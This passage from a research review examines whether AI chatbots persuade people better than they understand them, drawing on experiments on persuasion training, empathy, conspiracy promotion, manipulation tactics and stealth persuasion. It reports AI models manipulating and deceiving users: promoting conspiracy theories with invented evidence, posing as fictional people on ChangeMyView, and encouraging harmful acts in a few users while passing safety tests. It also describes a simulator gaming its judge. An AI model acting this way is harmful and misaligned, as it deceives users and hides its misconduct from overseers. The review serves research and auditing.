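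After training, the therapist model understood its users better in the sense that it acted on what it inferred about them, but it is less clear that its inferences improved. Llama 3 could probably already tell a dependent person from an independent one in a short description, and the training changed how it used that information. Real users would reveal much less about themselves than these descriptions did.

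Williams and colleagues point out that training on paid raters rarely teaches a model to tailor its responses to individuals. The model usually knows nothing about the rater, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. When users rate their own conversations, however, anything they reveal may help the model predict what they will reward.

This suggests one way a gap between persuading and understanding could arise. Training with anonymous raters would favour arguments that convince almost anyone, and would give a model little practice at finding the one that suits a particular person. The small benefit from personal data in the *Levers* study fits this explanation, but the benefit would also be small if people respond to much the same arguments. None of these experiments compared models trained with anonymous raters to models trained with known ones.

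### Giving a persuader a model of its listener

Developers can also train a persuader to use information about its listener. Han, Liu and You (2025) did this with two small models in *ToMAP*. The persuader first lists three objections that its opponent, another language model, might raise. A separate program then uses the conversation to predict how far the opponent agrees with each objection, and the persuader receives these predictions before it writes. During training, the persuader received a reward when the opponent came to agree more with its claim.

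The objections and predictions helped very little without the training. An untrained Qwen persuader moved its opponent by 8.4 points on a 100-point scale without them and by 8.2 points with them. GPT-4o improved from 10.2 to 11.7 points when it had them. The small Qwen persuader reached 19.2 points after training with this information.

The predictions mattered more than the objections. A persuader trained with only the list of objections moved its opponent by 11.9 points, compared with 14.7 points for one trained with neither the objections nor the predictions. When Han and colleagues replaced the predictions with the opponent's real answers, the persuader moved its opponent by 19.4 points, so the predictions were nearly as useful as the real answers.

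Some of this benefit disappeared with other opponents. The table shows the average shift in agreement for trained persuaders with and without the information.

| Opponent | Qwen, without | Qwen, with | Llama, without | Llama, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (used in training) | 14.7 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Phi-4 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

The Qwen persuader did worse with the information when it faced Llama 3.1. Its result against Phi-4 looks better, but the untrained Qwen persuader had already moved Phi-4 by 21.5 points. The Llama persuader kept an advantage against both new opponents, though a much smaller one than against its training opponent.

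These results show that a model of the listener can make a persuader more effective, at least against the listener it trained on. They don't show that the same would happen with people, and the *Levers* results on personal data give some reason to doubt it.

### Training models to imitate users

Training a model to write a user's next message convincingly may not teach it to understand that user. In their work on Turing rewards, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write such messages. A judge model saw a person's earlier messages and two versions of the next one, one real and one simulated, and rated which was more likely to be real. The simulator received a higher reward when the judge favoured its version. The researchers capped the reward because, in early trials, the simulator had learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

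Next, 360 people saw pairs of messages, one real and one simulated. For messages to chatbots, they took the simulated one for the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only learned to imitate examples. For Reddit comments, the figures were 50% and 41%. The simulator also improved in conversations about practical tasks, which it hadn't trained on. The judge's rating of how human it seemed rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7, and the similarity of its messages to what users had actually written rose from 0.18 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

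A simulator can sound like a user without predicting that user's next request very well. When Wang and colleagues gave the simulator only a summary of someone's traits, without the messages themselves, it sounded about as human as before but matched less of what the person had actually said. Another version, rewarded for matching the content of people's messages, got better at that but did not become much more convincing to the judge. A simulator that sounds human but doesn't predict people well is less useful for training an assistant to understand them, although it would still suit someone who wanted to impersonate them.

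### Training for empathy and theory of mind

To train a model in empathy, researchers need a score for how well it responds to someone's feelings. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users to produce this score. Each user had a personality, a problem and a hidden intention, and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The final score determined the model's reward.

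Training raised the average score of a small Qwen model from 13.3 to 79.2 on conversations about emotional problems. On everyday chat, which it hadn't trained on, its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. OpenAI's o3 scored lower than the trained model on the emotional conversations, at 62.7, but higher on everyday chat, at 83.0. Some of what the small model learned carried over to everyday chat, but much of its lead over o3 was specific to the training task.

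Even that lead may partly reflect skill at pleasing DeepSeek-V3 in particular, since it played the users in both training and testing. A user can also feel better without being understood. The researchers noticed that versions trained to answer without reasoning first tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". These versions still scored over 60 on the emotional conversations.

Theory-of-mind stories avoid this problem because each question has a right answer. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a small Qwen model for correct answers to questions about what characters believe. On one set of conversations, its accuracy rose from 27% to 91.5%. But on a benchmark not used in training, the original model scored 59.2%, and seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. Training on one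 set of stories could also lower accuracy on another.

The scores suggest that the model learned a shortcut. One benchmark asks questions at several levels, from where Anna thinks a ball is to where Anna thinks Ben thinks Clara thinks Dan thinks it is. The original model did best at the simplest level, but after training on the three simpler levels, it scored 73% on the simplest and 94% on the hardest. A model that had learned to track people's beliefs should do worse on the longer chains. The shortcut was probably some regularity in the stories, which a program wrote from templates.

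*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports a similar success, in which a model with half a billion parameters went from 24% to 86% on the hardest questions after training on simpler ones. The improvement carried over to longer questions of the same kind, but a model this small probably used a shortcut to score so high. Larger models may learn something more general from the same training.

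The same doubt applies to the fine-tuned model that was good at spotting liars in AISI's guessing game. Rewarding correct inferences clearly improves a model's score on the task it was trained on, but these studies give much weaker evidence that the model learns to understand people in other situations.

### Whether training explains the gap

The experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues come closest to showing a cause, because they changed the reward and observed what happened to the model. Neither measured both persuasion and understanding, so they can't show that preference training made today's chatbots better at persuading than at understanding, even if it made some older models more convincing or less willing to ask questions.

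The gap could already exist before preference training. Books and websites contain many finished arguments but rarely record what a particular reader thought at each step. Forums such as ChangeMyView are an exception.

Data for teaching models to understand people is also scarce in later training. To train a model to persuade, researchers only need people's ratings before and after a conversation, and the *Levers* study had more than 50,000 such conversations. To train a model to understand its users, someone has to record what those users believed or wanted, as Lubrano and colleagues did for 200 users. Developers may have much larger private datasets, but thumbs-up ratings don't provide this information.

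An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train copies of one pre-trained model, some on raters' approval, some on the success of whole conversations, some on records of what users believed and wanted, and one only to follow instructions. Each copy would then try to persuade the same kinds of people and state what each person believed. If only the copies trained on approval became better at persuading than at understanding, preference training would be a cause of the gap. If all the copies showed the same gap, the cause would more likely be pre-training or the difficulty of the tasks.

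## What the gap would mean for manipulation

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to sell a fake investment. The chatbot could send a million people the same confident pitch, full of figures and signed by an invented professor. Or it could chat with a widower for a week, learn that he is afraid of leaving his daughter nothing, and present the investment as a way to provide for her.

The pitch to a million people is mass persuasion. It needs good general arguments, a large audience and an appearance of authority, but hardly any understanding of the people who read it. The approach to the widower is targeted exploitation, which depends on working out what one man fears. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* warns about mass persuasion, because large volumes of persuasive text can do damage even if each message has a modest effect. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*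 (2026) describes research closer to the widower's case, on how AI can gather personal information and tailor messages to it.

### What weak understanding prevents

A model that persuades well but understands people badly would be better at mass persuasion than at targeted exploitation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general pitch persuades 2% of readers. Pitches aimed at readers' real weak points persuade 3%, and pitches aimed at the wrong ones persuade 0.5% because they seem odd or intrusive. If the model identified the weak point correctly half the time, tailored pitches would persuade 1.75% of readers, so a criminal would do better with the general pitch. At 80% accuracy, tailored pitches would persuade 2.5%. Tailoring works better than the general pitch once the model is right more than 60% of the time.

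A model's weak understanding of people protects them less than this suggests, because reaching a large audience can partly make up for it. A criminal who sends everyone the same pitch doesn't need to know who is lonely or short of money, since the people most open to the offer are the ones who reply.

Exploiting someone may also take less understanding than helping them. The woman who asked whether to quit her job is worried about money. A chatbot that knows only this could sell her an expensive loan. To advise her well, it would also need to know how long her savings would last and whether she really wants to leave. The small model that Williams and colleagues trained could pick out the few users who would reward harmful encouragement, but nothing suggests it understood much else about them.

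If models get better at understanding people, the same inferences will be useful for both helping and manipulating them. If a user wants to quit her job and a chatbot finds out how little she has saved, it could tell her to look for a new job before resigning, or it could tell a lender that she will be desperate in two months.

### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracies

General arguments from a chatbot can spread false beliefs roughly as well as they correct them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued either for or against the theory, and the person rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

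The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. The model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Its safeguards made almost no difference, since it tried to promote the conspiracy in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

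The truth had one advantage that doesn't show up in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a conspiracy, compared with 7% when it argued for one. All of these people started out undecided, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model could convert a firm sceptic.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief in the conspiracy by only 4.6 points when told to promote it, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when told to argue against it. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote the conspiracy, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did promote the conspiracy, its effect was 64% as large as without the accuracy instruction.

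A persuader can mislead people with true statements. Someone who wants to suggest that a town council covered up a water leak can truthfully say that the council held a closed meeting that week, without mentioning that it holds one every week. A fact-checker who looked at each claim separately would miss this kind of deception. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points.

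In the fourth experiment, the researchers used newer models with their normal safeguards and told them they could invent evidence. These are the results when the researchers asked the models to promote a conspiracy.

| Model | Tried to promote it (%) | Change in belief (points) | Claims that were false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | +23.2 | 41 |
| Grok 4 | 94 | +20.9 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | +16.1 | 89 |
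| GPT-5.2 | 21 | −14.0 | 4 |

The proportion of false claims was about half as high for Claude as for Grok, and Claude was at least as persuasive. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions. Resistance also depends on the topic. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. So Claude's safeguards covered extreme topics but not the conspiracy theories people chose in Costello and colleagues' experiment.

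After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a system then rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But these corrections came immediately, and the system making them had access to everything the first one had said. Victims of real manipulation may hear a correction weeks later or not at all.

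People were also more careful about what they would share. In the fourth experiment, models that argued against a conspiracy lowered the share of people who would publicly post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Models that argued for one raised that share by 9 points at most, an increase that could be due to chance. The posts were hypothetical, but the results suggest that false beliefs from private conversations spread less easily than the shifts in belief alone would imply.

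Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Among the most easily persuaded quarter, hearing a model argue for a conspiracy rather than against it made a difference of 39.1 points, compared with 17.5 among the least easily persuaded quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political views, religion and age made no clear difference.

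This differs from the targeting in the *Levers* study, where personal data did little to help models choose arguments. A manipulator might gain more by choosing whom to approach than what to tell them, and knowing that someone trusts AI takes far less understanding than knowing what they fear.

### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

Costello and colleagues measured how far beliefs moved. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also measured how often a model used manipulative tactics. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made a decision about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement.

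About a third of them read cards with one-sided arguments. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a riskier fund, but was told not to deceive them. The rest talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perceptions.

A second model checked the policy conversations for eight such tactics. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them, and in 8.8% of those from the model that wasn't. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's views on policy and getting them to sign petitions, and both did better than the cards.

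Results were less consistent on the other two topics. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing their views or getting them to stake money. On supplements, it reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did. The researchers didn't count tactics in these conversations, so the best evidence on whether a model that manipulates more often also succeeds more often comes from the policy conversations, where more manipulation brought no clear gain.

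In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups and making people doubt the world around them were associated with more. But these are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear when a listener was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

A safety test that counts manipulative phrases can therefore miss a model that changes minds without them. The test is still useful, because trying to bypass someone's judgement wrongs them even if the attempt fails.

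Akbulut and colleagues tested tactics a manipulator could try on anybody. They leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work, so their results don't show whether a threat aimed at the widower's actual fear would work better than a general one.

The model had its largest effects on the investment task, which comes closest to fraud. People divided an imaginary $1,000 between two invented funds, then decided whether to stake a bonus of about $1 on their choice. Persuading someone to risk a dollar in an experiment is much easier than persuading them to transfer their savings. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary of the research, adds that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

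### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In all of these experiments, the persuader started with the listener's attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, which 3,160 American voters used for everyday questions. The researchers paid the voters to hold at least ten conversations a week but let them choose the topics.

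After four weeks of normal use, one group's assistant began to argue against each member's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this only in passing, when there was a natural opening, and at most once per conversation. Everyone else kept the ordinary assistant, though some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

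Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a plausible range from zero to 0.069. The single conversation in which the persuasion was open moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the stealth effect amounts to 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the effect of the open conversation to 21 points.

Many people never heard the message. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then gave all users an economics news story and suggested financial topics to discuss, but 40% of the stealth group still reached the end without basic income coming up.

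A short calculation separates the rarity of the arguments from their weakness. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the assistant could influence only people who heard its argument, its effect on them was:

0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 (approximately)

The unrounded figures give 0.068. The open conversation was about ten times as effective as the stealth campaign across the whole group, but only about five times as effective among people who heard the argument. So rarity explains a factor of two, and something else must explain the remaining factor of five. One likely reason is the length of the arguments, since stealth conversations typically contained 54 words about basic income and the open one contained 212. Some of the effect may also have faded. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours before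 the final survey, the estimate for those who heard the argument was 0.14, though these people chose their own topics and may have differed in other ways.

The third of people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the argument 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

Although this campaign was restrained, people in the stealth group were somewhat more likely than users of the ordinary assistant to think the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they didn't trust it any less or use it less during the study.

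Velez and colleagues tested a change in instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. But they chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election. Their result is strong evidence that passing remarks do little, at least over eight weeks. It is much less informative about targeted exploitation, because although the assistant knew each person's view of basic income, it was instructed to mention a policy, not to look for a weakness.

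### Does laboratory persuasion overstate real influence?

Before Velez and colleagues published these results, Simon argued that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, similarly distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. Simon cites their estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with $100,000 could therefore persuade between about 1,300 and 2,100 voters instead of 1,000. The additional voters could decide a close race, but this advantage is much smaller than the almost negligible cost of generating text might suggest.

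In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) guesses that AI is more persuasive overall than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional. He gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to AI's wins in experiments. But successful covert persuasion would be hard to see, so a lack of visible effects is weaker evidence than a field experiment like that of Velez and colleagues.

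Linch also describes a contrary case, in which researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments by GPT-4o on ChangeMyView. Its accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of users did. In some comments, the model posed as an invented person, such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. These false identities gave the arguments an authority that the model didn't have. But people post on ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their views, so the model had their attention from the start. The case shows that persuasion can work outside a laboratory when people are willing to listen, which is consistent with Simon's argument.

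Sceptics about real-world influence also have to consider people who keep coming back to a chatbot. Someone who talks to a companion every evening already gives it their attention, and daily users of Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots grew more attached to them. It isn't clear that attachment makes people easier to persuade. In the stealth experiment, the effect was 0.060 among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 among the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

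People can also come to feel close to a chatbot that has little information about them if they use it repeatedly. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile based on a questionnaire, and one had no information about the person. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, so memory could still influence how much a manipulator learns.

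Personal agents could avoid the problem of attention altogether. An agent that books a user's travel or summarises the news decides which options or stories the user sees, without waiting for a conversation to reach the right topic. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that AI could also influence a person through allies and social media, until it shaped nearly everything they saw. This argument concerns systems with far more reach than a single chatbot, and no experiment has tested it. It does show that the sceptics are assuming people can ignore the persuader.

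A political campaign has to shift many people to win an election, but a fraudster can make money from one victim in a thousand, even if the average effect is close to zero. A chatbot would also have many more natural openings to recommend a bad loan than to change someone's view on abortion. In Velez and colleagues' data, everyday money and work topics appeared in 4.5% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. None of these studies measured how many people a chatbot could defraud, so the weak results for political persuasion shouldn't reassure anyone about scams.

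### Limiting persuasion and limiting inference

Safeguards can restrict what a model does to persuade people, or what it learns about them and how it uses that knowledge. Most existing rules and tests deal with persuasion.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate, for example, removed about two thirds of its ability to promote conspiracies and hardly affected its ability to correct them. But this offers little protection against targeted exploitation, because the sentence that frightens the widower may be true. A person who wants to mislead others can also leave the instruction out, so the requirement would protect the public only if developers trained models to be accurate regardless of their instructions. GPT-5.2's behavior suggests that this is possible. People who can retrain a model may still be able to remove the safeguard, as Costello and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

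Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of manipulation. According to Akbulut and colleagues' study of harmful manipulation, it prohibits practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A man who loses his savings would meet that condition more easily than a million people whose opinions each shift slightly. In their own experiments, the researchers also count outcomes short of significant harm, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. By this description, the article restricts exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but a company could still infer what those vulnerabilities are.

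AI companies have set their own limits. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. A model that reaches it needs further safeguards, and Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public.

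The threshold depends on how much a model changes people, so a model that became much better at reading them would reach it only if tests revealed the effect on them. Tests that leave out personalised manipulation could miss that effect. The framework adds lower thresholds for "significant" harm in some areas, such as biological weapons, but not for manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little accountability to outsiders. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation under a framework xAI wrote itself.

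Controls on memory and profiling limit inference more directly. A user could switch off a chatbot's memory, or a company could keep what people tell its assistant away from its advertising business. Without memory, a chatbot would have no record that the widower mentioned his daughter last month. But it could ask him again, and still infer a good deal from the current conversation. In Zaman and Garimella's data, the first 5% of a chat history held most of the information about a user's gender and country.

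Forgetting also makes a chatbot less helpful. The tenant who wanted to renew her lease would have to say so every time she asked for a letter. Restricting what a company may do with an inference would inconvenience her less than preventing it, because the chatbot could use her plans to write the letter but not to sell her something. Such a rule is harder to enforce, since outsiders can't easily tell which facts influenced a recommendation.

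Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send chatbots the same questions over time and look for answers that become more political. This should work well against mass persuasion, because auditors would get the same messages as everyone else. A chatbot that exploits only certain users could show no sign of this to an auditor, just as Williams and colleagues' model kept its normal scores on standard safety tests while it encouraged 2% of its users to do harmful things. To catch it, auditors would need test accounts with user histories, including some for fictional users who are lonely, indebted or recently bereaved.
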